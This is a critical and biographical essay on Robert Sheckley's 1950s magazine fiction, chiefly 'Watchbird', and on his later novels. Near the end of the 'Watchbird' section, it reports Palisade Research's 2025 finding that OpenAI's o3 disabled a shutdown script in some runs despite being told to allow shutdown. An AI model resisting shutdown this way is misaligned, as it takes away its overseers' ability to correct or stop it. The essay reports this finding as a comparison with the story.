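# Robert Sheckley, science fiction satirist and author of "Watchbird"

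## The magazine boom and the Galaxy years, 1928–1961

Robert Sheckley (1928–2005) was an American science fiction writer who sold short, comic and rather bleak stories to magazines in the 1950s. Many of them begin with an arrangement that sounds almost sensible, such as letting people who want to kill hunt one another or letting a family buy now and pay later, and follow it until it turns monstrous. Readers still come to Sheckley for these plots and for the jokes. He also wrote novels, thrillers and scripts over five decades, but according to SF Encyclopedia's *Sheckley, Robert*, the early magazine work is almost certainly what people know best.

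Sheckley grew up in Maplewood, New Jersey, the son of an insurance man. In the autobiographical essay in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, Sheckley (2004) remembers standing in the corner magazine store, reading the science fiction he could not afford to buy and wanting to write it. He also admired O. Henry, who was known for surprise endings. At seventeen he enlisted in the army, partly to earn money for college, and spent most of his service in Korea walking guard duty on the 38th parallel. His captain ordered him to write an article about the company for the regimental newspaper, then kept rejecting it because the captain's part was too small. Sheckley enlarged the part until the account was pure invention, then refused to do more. A week later he was digging ice out of ditches as punishment for taking his laundry out of camp without a pass, as everybody did. The critic Alan Farr, in *American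 Doppelgangers from "The Gelded Age"*, supposes that Korea sharpened Sheckley's eye for the tricks of people in authority, and the laundry punishment is decent support for that guess. After the army, Sheckley went through New York University in two and a half years and took a writing class there with the novelist Irwin Shaw.

### Selling stories in 1952

Sheckley wanted to join a trade that depended on short fiction. For decades the pulps, magazines printed on cheap, rough paper, had supplied Americans with stories of crime, adventure and space travel. By the early 1950s, most science fiction titles were small "digest" magazines. Each needed new stories for every issue and paid by the word. Freelance writers had no salary and no guarantee that their next story would sell. An agent took a commission on each sale in return for keeping track of what editors wanted, submitting manuscripts and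 negotiating payment.

After university Sheckley had a wife, a baby and a job at Wright Aeronautical in New Jersey, where he x-rayed jet engine parts. When his union went on strike, it did not need him on the picket line, so he went home and wrote stories as fast as he could for several weeks. He went back to work when the strike ended, and over the following months the stories began to sell. He sold the first, "Final Examination", to the magazine *Imagination*, which ran it in its May 1952 issue. He found an agent in Frederik Pohl, also a science fiction writer, who told him, "I'll sell every word of science fiction you write." Sheckley quit his factory job, rented the spare room of a dentist's suite in Fort Lee and went there every day to write. By his own account, he sold almost everything he wrote.

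The publication dates support his account, though age may have made him nostalgic. In December 1952 *Galaxy* printed two of his stories and its rival *Astounding* printed a third. The early 1950s were an excellent time for a new writer to start, and during 1953 his fiction appeared in at least six magazines, several of them now forgotten.

For the first two or three years, Sheckley wrote at least a story a week, and sometimes two or three. He had to write that many because his stories were short. *Galaxy* paid a minimum of three cents a word, which equalled the best rates in the field, but for years he had trouble getting past 1,500 words, and a story of that length earned $45 at the minimum rate. When his first marriage broke up in the middle of the decade, he moved into a cold-water flat in Hell's Kitchen that was heated by a kerosene stove and rented for $13.80 a month.

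Some markets outside science fiction paid better. *Playboy*, one of the glossy general magazines that writers called slicks, paid a flat $1,500 for a short story, more than twelve times *Galaxy*'s minimum for a 4,000-word story. Sheckley sold stories to *Playboy* but could not count on it for income. He also wrote fifteen episodes of *Captain Video*, a television serial about a hero in space, for about $100 a script. The producers were in a hurry because his was the only script that suited an advertiser offering a plastic space helmet, and a messenger collected his pages every evening. The fifteen scripts together earned him about as much as one *Playboy* story. He saw no artistic or, at those rates, financial reason to continue writing for television.

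### What Gold wanted

H. L. Gold was the editor who mattered most to Sheckley. He had started *Galaxy* in October 1950, when an Italian publisher looking for a new American magazine asked him for ideas. The leading magazine of the day, *Astounding*, leaned towards technology, and its editor, John W. Campbell, had lately become absorbed in Dianetics, the system of mental therapy from which Scientology grew. Gold was interested in psychology, sociology and humour. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Galaxy Science Fiction*, readers most associated his magazine with irony and social satire, and Sheckley was one of the four writers who typified that approach. Black Gate's *Galaxy Science Fiction, April 1951* recounts that when costs rose in 1951, Gold raised the cover price from 25 to 35 cents rather than pay writers less or buy worse paper.

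Sheckley had little interest in engineering, which would have counted against him at *Astounding* but hardly mattered at *Galaxy*. The blogger Steve (2018) illustrates this in *SF Stories I'm Reading* with a minor story, "Subsistence Level" (August 1954). Its hero cannot bear to be crowded, so he drags his wife from the Gobi Desert to the southern polar cap and then to the asteroid belt, moving on each time neighbours arrive. Their supposedly heroic pioneering consists of supervising robots for five hours a day. The comedy relies on a frontier myth and a disapproving mother-in-law and needs no physics.

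Gold told Sheckley he would be glad to see everything he wrote first. Sheckley agreed because nobody in the field paid better, though he saved some time to write for the old pulps he had loved as a boy. At least ten of his stories, including "Watchbird", ran in *Galaxy* between November 1952 and December 1953. The two men became friends. Gold's wartime experiences had left him with acute agoraphobia, so he edited from his apartment, largely by telephone, and hosted visitors there. Sheckley was a regular at the Friday-night poker games, where the composer John Cage also played and won, smiling and silent.

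It is unclear how heavily Gold edited Sheckley. SF Encyclopedia's *Gold, H L* notes that Gold was known for overediting and for feeding ideas to his contributors, who turned some of them into famous stories. The encyclopedia's entry on the magazine calls his tampering notorious and unnecessary. In his essay, Sheckley does not complain of overediting or mention Gold giving him a plot by telephone; he remembers that Gold liked his work and paid well. The titles may show some of Gold's editing. "One Man's Poison", published in *Galaxy* in December 1953, became "Untouched by Human Hands" when Sheckley collected it the following year, and "Keep Your Shape" became "Shape". Sheckley may have been restoring his own titles, or he may have thought of better ones.

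The first-look arrangement also helps to explain his pseudonyms, since an editor who bought so much from one writer needed some way of hiding it. The December 1952 *Galaxy* carried "Cost of Living" under Sheckley's name and "The Leech" under the name Phillips Barbee. Two of the seven stories in the July 1956 issue were his, one under his own name and one as "Finn O'Donnevan". While *Galaxy* was serialising his first novel in the winter of 1958–59, the O'Donnevan byline appeared in one of the same issues and "Ned Lang" in another. Sheckley signed about ten stories as O'Donnevan.

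Ballantine published Sheckley's first collection, *Untouched by Human Hands*, in 1954, and SF Encyclopedia ranks it among the finest debut volumes in the field. *Citizen in Space* followed in 1955, *Pilgrimage to Earth* in 1957, and *Notions: Unlimited* and *Store of Infinity* in 1960. "Specialist", one of the best-known stories in the first collection, is about a crew of aliens who join their bodies to form a living spaceship. They have lost their Pusher, the member that drives the ship faster than light, and go looking for another. The Pushers turn out to be humans, who have forgotten their purpose and taken up war and machinery instead.

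### "Cost of Living"

Sheckley's method is easiest to see in "Cost of Living", where he changes very little. He takes the instalment plan, which was familiar in 1952, and lengthens the term of the loan. Carrin, the main character, is at home on his day off in an American suburb of identical houses. He is thirty-nine, and medicine has given him another hundred years to live. He earns $3,000 a year and owes a little over $203,000 to Avignon Electric, which made most of the contents of his house.

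The company's finance man, Mr. Pathis, calls to point out pleasantly that Carrin will not live long enough to pay. The customary solution is for Carrin to sign over the first thirty years of his son's adult earnings. Pathis says that the average man now lives like a king, that the boy enjoys the appliances too, and that the debt is really an investment, but he never threatens Carrin. When Carrin wonders whether he is getting in too deep, Pathis laughs and mentions a neighbour who has mortgaged his grandchildren's lifetime earnings. Laws that the company "helped formulate and pass" protect a customer's necessities. Carrin signs, then buys a $535 machine that will let him run the house by pushing one button instead of half a dozen, and charges it to his son's account.

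Sheckley has Carrin do the work of Pathis, the salesman, which makes the satire subtler than if Pathis were a villain and Carrin a victim. That evening Carrin's son, Billy, says he wants to go to Mars and asks why he has debts. Carrin, who had also wanted to go to Mars, answers with Pathis's arguments. He grows angry at the boy's ingratitude and lets slip that he too began adult life paying off his father's debts.

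Alongside the sales pitch, the story includes a suicide that nobody can explain. Pathis is amazed that Miller, a neighbour, killed himself just after buying a car that could do 350 miles an hour, and he seems most bothered that Miller used a piece of rope when he had every modern convenience in the house. Carrin goes to his night shift, where he presses a button on each new washing machine and each one announces that it is ready for the wash. He thinks how fine it would have been to be a rocket pilot, "to push a button and go to Mars." The line is cruel because Carrin can imagine even the life he regrets not having only as another appliance.

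### "Seventh Victim" and its film

"Seventh Victim" (*Galaxy*, April 1953) makes a much larger change and hides it behind the same office manners. In the opening, reproduced on the audiobook publisher's page, Stanton Frelaine sits at his desk waiting for the mail, too restless to work on an advertisement. An official notice is two weeks late because the government is behind schedule "as usual". His partner comes in limping from an old gunshot wound. The reader learns only gradually that the firm sells bulletproof clothing and that the notice will name a person for Frelaine to kill.

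In "Seventh Victim", governments have concluded after a fourth world war that some people need violence, and have set up an Emotional Catharsis Bureau to supply it. Volunteers join the Hunt, taking turns as hunter and victim, and those who complete ten successful hunts are admitted to an exclusive club. The blog post *There Is No Substitute for Murder* (2016) quotes the story's defence of the scheme: "the people who wanted to kill could do so", and the rest did not have to. There are no more big wars, "Just hundreds of thousands of small ones." The argument is uncomfortably hard to answer if the killers are volunteers and the alternative is world war, which may be why teachers took to the story. SFFaudio's *Robert Sheckley's Seventh Victim* (2011) reports that it has appeared in introductory textbooks of both psychology and philosophy, though the reviewer was at first surprised by how little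 there seemed to be in it.

The plot has a twist ending in the manner of O. Henry. Frelaine's seventh victim is a woman, Janet Patzig, whom he finds sitting in the open at a café. She says she could not bring herself to shoot the man she was assigned and is now waiting for her own hunter. Frelaine deceives people professionally, but he believes her story, which flatters him. He falls in love, confesses that he is her hunter and proposes. She kisses him, lights a cigarette and shoots him with a gun built into the lighter, delighted that she can now join the Tens Club.

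In a piece about the film for a 1984 book, Sheckley insisted that neither version had much to do with violence. He called the story a commentary on love, the need for excitement and self-deception, and said that thinking it addressed the problem of violence was like taking Swift's *A Modest Proposal* for a study of Irish eating habits. The ending supports him, since the story develops the Hunt only enough to make a love affair lethal.

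The producer Carlo Ponti bought the story and gave it to the director Elio Petri, whose film *La decima vittima* (*The 10th Victim*) opened in Italy in 1965. Petri swapped the roles, so that Ursula Andress hunts Marcello Mastroianni, and added a tea company as a sponsor, for which she wants to stage a perfect kill. Sheckley rather liked the film, apart from Mastroianni's blond hair, and novelized it under its English title. Two sequels followed in the 1980s but were not much admired.

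"The Prize of Peril", which opened the May 1958 issue of *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, is about a contestant on a television show who will win a fortune if he survives a week hunted by men hired to kill him. West German television filmed it in 1970 and a French director in 1983, both well before reality television made the story seem predictive.

### The comic inferno

The English novelist Kingsley Amis used the phrase "comic inferno" in *New Maps of Hell* (1960), one of the first serious critical studies of science fiction. Farr defines the term as an ironic dystopia in which technology has gone out of control and left people at the mercy of machines. Critics have applied it to Sheckley ever since, and Gregory Stephenson used it as the title of his 1997 book about Sheckley.

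On that definition, the phrase fits some of the stories better than others. It suits "Watchbird", where machines built to prevent murder do great harm. "Cost of Living" is a poor fit because every machine in that story works; the man Carrin relieves at the factory has not seen a faulty one all year. "Seventh Victim" has almost no machines. People who are well-meaning, or at least polite, run these hells, and most of the inhabitants would say they were doing well. The phrase is more useful without the mad technology, as a name for a damnation that is funny to read about.

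Critics also disagree about how political the comedy is. Farr places Sheckley among the liberal satirists who resisted the conformity and red-baiting of the McCarthy years. He reads the stories as allegories of American greed, cowardice and prejudice that escaped trouble because they looked like fantasy. He also cites the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, who thought that half of Sheckley's stories were built on inversion. In "All the Things You Are", for example, human beings are the monsters, and their smell is poison to the aliens they meet. But Sheckley thought of himself as a pulp craftsman. Writing about a later job for radio, he said he liked technical problems "without a lot of collegiate chatter about meaning", and he avoided studying his own methods for fear of breaking them. SF Encyclopedia describes something bleaker than protest, a nihilism that Sheckley dressed "in sheep's clothing"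 by telling it through the genre's ordinary plots. "Cost of Living" fits that reading better, because Carrin would probably find another company to owe if Avignon Electric were gone.

### The market shrinks

Sheckley later called his years writing for *Galaxy* the best of his short-story output. That period ended soon after the 1950s. In February 1959 *Galaxy* switched from monthly to bimonthly publication, which gave writers who depended on it half as many chances to appear each year. The issues were thicker, but larger type took up part of the extra space. In 1961 a car accident forced Gold to retire, and he moved to California. Frederik Pohl, Sheckley's former agent, succeeded him, having already looked after the magazine for most of that year.

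Sheckley had a friend in the editor's chair, but there were fewer magazines to sell to. Television was taking their readers, titles were folding, and a writer living on a story a week needed many editors. He grew restless. He had already sold Gold a first novel, *Immortality, Inc.*, as a serial, and he now began to put more of his time into books, including a series of paperback thrillers about a secret agent.

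## "Watchbird" and the other stories about machines

"Watchbird" is about small flying machines that sense when somebody is about to commit murder and knock that person down with an electric shock. They work well for a few weeks, but then they start protecting fish, flies, cars and potatoes too, and by doing their job they bring the whole country to a standstill. *Galaxy* printed the story in February 1953 with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller. According to SFF Remembrance, the same issue carried Theodore Sturgeon's "A Saucer of Loneliness" and the last instalment of a Clifford Simak novel.

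### The definition

In "Watchbird," a police captain explains the science, which he half remembers from the Sunday supplements. Researchers found that most murderers give off an unusual brain wave just before they kill, and that their glands behave oddly too. The first detector was too big to move, and few murderers came near it. Smaller units in police stations did little better because officers could not reach the crime in time, so the engineers built detectors that could fly.

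Some murderers show none of these signs. For their sake the watchbird has learning circuits, the parts that let it widen its own definition of murder from experience. Without the circuits, the machines would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. Gelsen, one of the seven manufacturers, once testified in favour of the circuits and now has doubts about them. His chief engineer, Macintyre, calms him by going through the five conditions built into the machine:

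1. Its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes give most murderers away.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. Data that fit the definition of murder can reveal these other murderers.

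In "Watchbird," Macintyre calls the system "foolproof." The conditions that define murder for the machines do not define a living organism or mention human beings or the law. They also direct the machines to look for murderers who do not resemble murderers, so a calm brain is no defence. Each watchbird passes what it learns to all the others, so a new definition formed by one immediately spreads to the rest. Nobody monitors the watchbirds and they have no central control, though they return to the factory once a week for a repair check.

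Standard Ebooks' *Short Fiction* notes that Sheckley wrote about detecting murder in advance three years before Philip K. Dick did in "The Minority Report". Dick built his plot on the problem of punishing people for what they have not yet done. In "Watchbird", some bored policemen discuss this problem. One asks how these can be crimes if nobody has committed them, and another asks whether anyone will arrest the would-be killer. The captain says he does not know how they will work that out, and nobody in the story raises it again.

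### From the gunman to the Hawks

The first man a watchbird stops is Dinelli, a frightened thief who gives off all the usual signs as he points a gun at a grocer. Greco, a hired killer, gives off none of them because shooting a stranger does not excite him, but by then the network has gathered enough other data for a watchbird to recognise what he is doing. It knocks him down twice, and when he keeps trying to aim, it kills him. His intended victim walks to his car without noticing. The original directives allowed watchbirds to kill as a last resort, but Macintyre's summary left this out. Violent crime falls by half and then by half again, and Gelsen concludes that he was wrong to worry.

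Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and Gelsen has the packers mechanise their slaughtering. "I never liked that business myself," he says. This avoids the definition of murder, which covers only acts by living organisms, because machines do not yet count as living. Another watchbird gets into a prison and prevents an execution, flattening the warden and two guards. One guard shouts that this isn't murder, but the definition has no exception for killing by the state. Hunters cannot shoot deer, and a farmer cannot whip his horse, because the definition includes maltreatment. A fisherman, one of several hundred callers, telephones to complain that the watchbirds will not let him fish although his family is starving.

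Sheckley chose these early mistakes slyly, because some readers will side with the machine. An opponent of the death penalty might welcome a watchbird in the execution chamber, and a vegetarian might welcome one in a Chicago slaughterhouse. It is harder to side with the watchbirds that stop an old man from swatting a fly with a rolled newspaper. They give him only a mild shock, but he has a weak heart and dies.

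By now Washington has ordered a temporary shutdown. The birds have no central switch, so the manufacturers have to wait for each one to come in for its weekly check. One manufacturer, Monroe, turns off about a quarter of its birds this way, and the rest notice. Switching off a watchbird stops its functions, and Gelsen guesses that the machines have classed themselves as living organisms for that reason. When a senior engineer in his own plant tries to turn one off, it knocks him unconscious. Gelsen protests that the machines have no sense of self-preservation, and in a way he is right, because a watchbird protects itself for the same reason it protects a fly. The birds still have a built-in order to return for repairs, but the order to preserve life is stronger, so they stay in the air.

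Because the watchbirds consider themselves alive, they conclude that other running machines are alive too. A tired driver named Jackson pulls over for a nap and finds that he cannot turn off his car's ignition. The watchbirds also treat turning off a radio as murder. In an operating theatre, a watchbird drives a surgeon away from his patient and stands guard while the patient dies, because its definition of murder covers acts of violence but not letting someone die. For the same reason, cattle starve in their pens while the watchbirds protect the hay. Eventually the watchbirds class the Earth as a living organism and forbid ploughing.

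The watchbirds also try to police the rest of nature. They kill wolves for attacking rabbits and rabbits for attacking vegetables. "A butterfly was executed, caught in the act of outraging a rose," Sheckley writes. Because there are only a few thousand watchbirds, ordinary homicide rises by 50 per cent while they are attacking spiders, and the police get their old jobs back.

The watchbirds become deadlier because they misread statistics. Each wider definition of murder covers more of ordinary life, so the number of murders they record rises sharply. They take the increase as proof that mild shocks have failed, and they start shocking to kill. A human analyst could make the same mistake with a new crime category.

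Macintyre remembers that a germ nearly wiped out Australia's rabbits, which gives the engineers the idea of building a machine that preys on watchbirds. The Hawks are faster, better armoured and quicker to learn. They too fly without outside control, because remote control would be too slow, and the engineers leave out any restricting circuits to save time. The Hawks bring down seventy-two watchbirds one day but only fifty the next, because each bird that falls warns the others how it happened. The engineers have reversed the watchbirds' instruction but again left "living organism" undefined. The story ends when a Hawk, built only to kill a certain kind of metallic living organism, discovers that there are other kinds.

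The watchbirds don't hate anyone. Sheckley calls them patient, gallant and once even angry, but he also states that they have no consciousness and can neither hope nor fear failure. Much of the comedy comes from describing events in their terms. The old man with the newspaper is a "Murderer!", and all life depends on "carefully balanced murders". Sheckley reports the death of a blade of grass as solemnly as the assassination of a president, and the watchbirds would not distinguish between the two.

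### Seven companies and a government

The people in charge are cheerful and in a hurry. The President, with the consent of Congress, sets up a watchbird division for every city and town. The government divides the country into seven areas and gives each manufacturer a monopoly in one of them, because it believes watchbird service, like telephone service, should not have competition. The companies get priority on metals and manpower. Their factories have been ready for months, and one company president promises his first batch within the week.

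Gelsen objects feebly, telling the meeting that there may be a moral danger in letting a machine make decisions that belong to human beings. A fellow manufacturer replies that the watchbird will only reinforce what honest men have always decided. The government's representative is sympathetic but asks whether holding the machine back "on philosophical grounds" would be fair to the innocent people killed every year. Gelsen has no answer. Nobody suggests first trying the simpler machine, which stops 70 per cent of murders.

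Macintyre's reassurances are more interesting because most of them are true. He assumes Gelsen is afraid that the machines will become conscious and decide to rule the world, and Gelsen admits that his fear may be something like that. Macintyre explains that a watchbird has no more will of its own than a car or a thermometer. He is right, but this does not make the watchbirds safe. He has worked on the watchbird for six years and has never felt he needed an opinion about it.

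When the famine begins, the president of Monroe opens the emergency meeting by saying that the watchbirds were a government project and that the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial". Gelsen despises this, though he too is forwarding dozens of lawsuits to Washington. At the end he tells Macintyre that he does not blame him: "It's me. It's everyone." This answer is more decent than Monroe's, but it does little to help a farmer who is suing.

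### Is Gelsen right?

Once complaints are coming in by the hundred, Macintyre concedes that they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen replies that to do so properly they would first have to know what murder is, and why it is, and that if they knew that, they would not need the watchbirds. The second half of his reply is wrong. Even with a perfect definition of murder, Greco's victim would still have needed a guard. In the captain's history of the invention, the early detectors could recognise a murderer, but the police still arrived too late. Gelsen has a better case if he means that people who understood the causes of murder could remove them. But that would be slow, and it is hard to see how it would stop Greco, who kills because somebody pays him.

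Macintyre thinks the machines only need to be told that some things which look like murder are not. If the engineers had written "human being" instead of "living organism" in the conditions, the watchbirds would not have intervened over the slaughterhouse, the horse, the deer, the fish, the fly, the car or the soil, and would have had no reason to resist being switched off. They would still have intervened in the execution and the operation, so the engineers would have had to write exceptions for the state and for surgeons. They would also have needed one for self-defence, which already matters in the grocer's shop, where the grocer is advancing on Dinelli and threatening to break every bone in his body. People disagree about some of these exceptions, so Gelsen is right that engineers cannot settle the definition alone. But courts manage with an imperfect definition of murder, and a few mistakes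 about self-defence would not have caused a famine.

At the emergency meeting, Gelsen argues more broadly that people should use machines, "but not as judges and teachers and fathers". The plot partly supports him about judges. A watchbird decides what counts as murder, passes sentence and carries it out in a second or two, and Jackson cannot appeal by explaining that his car is not alive. The story hardly deals with machines as teachers or fathers. The early weeks weaken his argument, because the machines were acting as judges then too, and the parks were safe at night.

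The plot makes a stronger case against a machine that nobody can correct. The definition was bad from the start, but the slaughterhouse incident exposed it while the damage was still small. If the watchbirds had had a central switch, the call from Washington would have ended the matter. Instead, the learning circuits made the definition worse, the shared data spread each error across the country, and nobody could stop it. The simpler machine would presumably have left the surgeon and the fishermen alone, since they don't give off a murderer's brain waves. On that reading, the country ruins itself trying to prevent the last 30 per cent of murders.

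Gelsen's own remedy is to let the watchbirds wear out. Macintyre has told him this will take six months to a year, and Gelsen himself has asked what people would eat in the meantime. He turns out to be right about the Hawks, but waiting might have starved much of the country. Sheckley seems to know this, since Gelsen leaves the meeting unsure whether he was right or "just another visionary", and whether he even knew what he meant.

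The University of Sydney's *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* reads the story as a cautionary tale about using AI to solve human problems, and blames the machines' absolute literal-mindedness. Researchers now call this a misspecified goal, meaning that the machine follows an instruction that differs from what its makers wanted. The watchbirds' refusal to be switched off also has a modern counterpart. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group, set OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer might shut down before it had finished. In some runs o3 disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Both cases can be explained without a fear of death, but the causes differ. The watchbird's makers wrote its rules by hand, so Macintyre can recite them and, too late, find the fault. Nobody wrote a rule telling o3 to stay on, so there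 is no such rule to read and correct. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded the model for getting round obstacles. Literal-mindedness is also not the main problem with such models, which can tell fishing from murder.

### "Ask a Foolish Question"

The watchbirds act on a bad definition without hesitation. Answerer, the machine in Sheckley's "Ask a Foolish Question" (1953), has the opposite failing, because it does nothing until somebody words a question correctly. A vanished race built it as a service to less sophisticated races and left it alone on a planet to wait for visitors. It knows everything and can answer any valid question, but nobody ever asks one.

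Three parties question Answerer. Lek, who strides from star to star, belongs to a race that has gathered something called purple since the dawn of time and piled it in a mound, and he asks why. Answerer knows, but the explanation is part of a larger one that Lek has not asked about, so it tells him that his question has no meaning. A group of eighteen beings ask why a nineteenth appears whenever eighteen of them meet, and how things can be in different places if there is no distance, but they don't get a useful answer either.

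The last visitors are human. Lingman, an old biologist with a failing heart, has spent his life tracing the legends of Answerer and wants to ask it what life is and what death is. His young partner, Morran, is a physicist with many more questions. Answerer tells them that life is only part of something else, and that the universe as they see it is an illusory concept. Morran asks it to reply in its own terms, but it can only answer questions. When he asks about death, it says that it cannot explain an anthropomorphism. This briefly excites the two men, but they get no further.

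Lingman understands the trouble before Morran does. He says that if someone asked him why he was born under Scorpio, he could not answer in terms of the zodiac, because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. To Answerer, their physics and biology may be no better than astrology. While Morran is still pacing and complaining, Lingman closes his eyes and dies leaning against a wall. Sheckley is usually quicker to joke about death, but here he prepares for it quietly, with several glimpses of the skull showing through the old man's face.

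Answerer finally remembers something its builders had forgotten, that to ask a question one must "already know most of the answer". This resembles Gelsen's argument about murder, but it works better here because the visitors want knowledge and would need most of it to ask properly, whereas Gelsen's customers wanted somebody to stop Greco.

The plot makes Answerer look somewhat less useful than it is. Answerer can tell its visitors that a question is faulty and roughly why, and patient people could learn a good deal from a long run of such replies. Lingman makes much the same point when he observes that they have at least found out their assumptions are wrong. But he has only hours to live, Lek is too proud to stay, and the eighteen vanish. The builders are also to blame. Answerer reflects that they should have made some allowance for "semantic nonsense" and let it try to untangle what people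 meant. Like the watchbird's engineers, they assumed that the users and the machine would mean the same things by the same words.

### "Watchbird" on radio and television

ABC radio dramatised "Watchbird" for *Tales of Tomorrow*, a short-lived science fiction series. SFFaudio lists the play at about 28 minutes, compared with 47 for an unabridged reading released in 2010 by LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project. Tangent Online's *Watchbird* dates the broadcast to 1 January 1953 and calls it the first episode of the series. That would be a month before the cover date of the magazine that published the story. The producers could have worked from an advance copy, but the broadcast date needs better evidence.

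The record of television adaptations is less clear. Tangent Online lists three: an episode of *The Twilight Zone*, an episode of *Babylon 5*, and an unaired 2007 episode of the anthology series *Masters of Science Fiction*. The first two are doubtful. Neither programme has an episode called "Watchbird", and the story of Gelsen and his factory would have fit poorly in *Babylon 5*, which told a continuous story about a space station. A script for *The Outer Limits* never aired.

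## The novels, 1958–1978

Sheckley wrote his first novel, which needed to be 60,000 words long, as though it were four stories, because he was used to writing very short ones. In *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, he recalls that his "short-story writer mind" found it easier to think of four segments of 15,000 words each. *Galaxy* serialized them as "Time Killer" between October 1958 and February 1959.

The novel has had three titles. Avalon Books published it in hardcover as *Immortality Delivered*, in 1958 by most accounts, though SF Encyclopedia's list of Sheckley's books gives 1959. According to Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2013), Avalon abridged the text against his wishes. Bantam restored the magazine text in its 1959 paperback and called it *Immortality, Inc.*, the title the novel has kept. The Bantam edition, which some bibliographies describe as enlarged, is longer only because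 Avalon had cut the book. The novel was nominated for the 1959 Hugo Award, which science fiction fans vote on.

Several of the later novels also began in magazines, and their titles often changed on the way.

| Magazine version | First book edition | Other title |
|---|---|---|
| "Time Killer", *Galaxy*, 1958–59 | *Immortality Delivered*, Avalon, 1958 | *Immortality, Inc.*, Bantam, 1959 |
| "Omega", *Amazing*, 1960 | *The Status Civilization*, Signet, 1960 | – |
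| "The Journey of Joenes", *Fantasy & Science Fiction*, 1962 | *Journey Beyond Tomorrow*, Signet, 1962 | *Journey of Joenes*, Sphere, 1978 |
| "Mindswap", *Galaxy*, 1965 | *Mindswap*, Delacorte, 1966 | – |
| – | *Dimension of Miracles*, Dell, 1968 | – |
| – | *Options*, Pyramid, 1975 | – |
| "Join Now" (a shorter version, as Finn O'Donnevan), *Galaxy*, 1958 | *Crompton Divided*, Holt, 1978 | *The Alchemical Marriage of Alistair Crompton*, Michael Joseph, 1978 |

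### *Immortality, Inc.*

Thomas Blaine, a junior yacht designer, dies in a car crash in 1958 and wakes in 2110 in another man's body. The Rex Corporation has brought his mind forward in time as a publicity stunt and is filming him, and somebody complains that he is "not really reacting to the shock". Rex then drops the campaign, afraid because moving people through time is illegal. An employee, Marie Thorne, makes Blaine sign a promise not to sue over the "unauthorized saving of his life". Blaine, once tall and lean and now short and beefy, must find his own way around New York. He sees a long queue and thinks he should join it, then realises that it leads to a suicide booth.

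In *Immortality, Inc.*, scientists in 2110 regard the mind as a web of energy that comes from the body and can outlive it. The shock of dying usually destroys the web, and Stuck in Book's *Immortality, Inc. by Robert Sheckley* puts the odds of surviving without help at one in a million. For a large fee, the Hereafter Insurance Corporation guarantees that a customer's mind will survive death and reach the Hereafter. For another fee, it supplies a new body to anyone who would rather stay on Earth. People who can afford neither can die in a booth and hope that their minds survive.

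Sheckley works out what else would follow if a mind could leave its body. It could also end up in the wrong place. James Enge, in *This Way to the Egress*, explains that a werewolf is a mind stuck inside a wolf, and a zombie is a mind attached to a body that can no longer quite sustain life. Bodies are traded, some supplied by people who have chosen to die and others by traffickers. Bored people swap bodies for new sensations, and smugglers move a mind from one body to the next until it reaches safety. Rich policyholders, who have little reason to fear death, hire armed men to hunt them across their estates so that they can die in style. Blaine cannot find work designing yachts, so he becomes one of the hunters.

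Sheckley, whose father worked in insurance, mainly satirizes the selling of the afterlife. Religions had at least offered it to the poor. Hereafter Insurance has proved that it exists and charges for it, so people spend their lives saving for the premium, even though nobody can describe what the afterlife is like.

Proof of an afterlife hasn't made anyone in *Immortality, Inc.* calmer, either. The critic Malcolm Kiniry, quoted in *Sheckley, Robert 1928-*, thought the novel's "climate of instability" was the most interesting thing about it. Blaine watches the head of Rex try to move into a new body. The company would be glad if Blaine saw how painless death was and quietly killed himself, as Balancing Frogs' *Immortality, Inc. by Robert Sheckley* (2011) points out. The head of Rex hopes to keep his status in the next world, and has arranged an Egyptian-style tomb with his personal helicopter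 inside. The transfer goes wrong. Thorne tells Blaine that mistakes may have ended for good in Blaine's time, but "Today nothing ever dies for certain."

The plot is much looser than the premise. Rex fetches a man across 152 years and then has no use for him, and Blaine drifts from one job or danger to the next until another mind tries to steal his body. Science Fiction Ruminations found that the book lacked cohesion and doubted that Sheckley's talents suited the novel as well as the short story. Kiniry thought this was the only one of the novels whose inventions formed a coherent world. They are both right. The insurance, the hunters, the zombies and the booths all follow from one change, just as Carrin's debts in "Cost of Living" follow from a longer loan, but many of Blaine's adventures could change places without much harm.

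The BBC adapted the novel for its series *Out of the Unknown* and later wiped the recording. Sheckley also sold the story to Ron Shusett, who turned it into *Freejack* (1992), a loose adaptation with Emilio Estevez, Rene Russo and Mick Jagger. Sheckley wrote that he "didn't think too much of the movie", maybe because he already knew the plot.

### Spies, convicts and islanders

In the 1960s, besides novelizing *The 10th Victim*, Sheckley wrote five paperback thrillers for Bantam about Stephen Dain, a government agent he described as ruthless "but with good liberal values". He later admitted that his idea of Iran and Arabia had been naive and owed a good deal to Kipling's *Kim*, Eric Ambler and Graham Greene. Disney loosely adapted another of his thrillers, *The Game of X* (1965), as *Condorman* (1981).

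*The Status Civilization* (1960) takes place on a planet where Earth dumps its criminals and the social order is upside down, so a respectable citizen has to be wicked all the time. SFBook's *The Status Civilization* describes the book as an ordinary survival-of-the-fittest prison-planet adventure for most of its length, before it suddenly turns into something else. The setting gives the hero an urgent reason to learn the local rules, a reason Blaine lacks for long stretches.

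The hero of *Journey Beyond Tomorrow* (1962) leaves a quiet Pacific island for an America obsessed with war. The Americans are blowing up one of Jupiter's moons to test a better bomb, and the Third World War soon follows. Sheckley presents the story as a set of legends told a thousand years later to explain why the world around the island lies in ruins. This form neatly solves his trouble with construction, because readers don't expect legends to fit together smoothly or a legendary innocent to have much inner life.

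### *Mindswap*

Frederik Pohl printed *Mindswap* complete in the June 1965 issue of *Galaxy*. Its hero, Marvin Flynn, is thirty-one and lives in Stanhope, a small town in upstate New York. Like everyone else he spends his weekends in Europe, and he has seen the sunken city of Miami, but he longs to leave the Earth. Only the very rich can travel to the stars in their own bodies, so other people swap minds with somebody on another planet who also wants a holiday. Marvin checks plastic toys with a fluoroscope for a living, much as Sheckley had once x-rayed jet engine parts. One day Marvin answers an advertisement from a Martian called Ze Kraggash.

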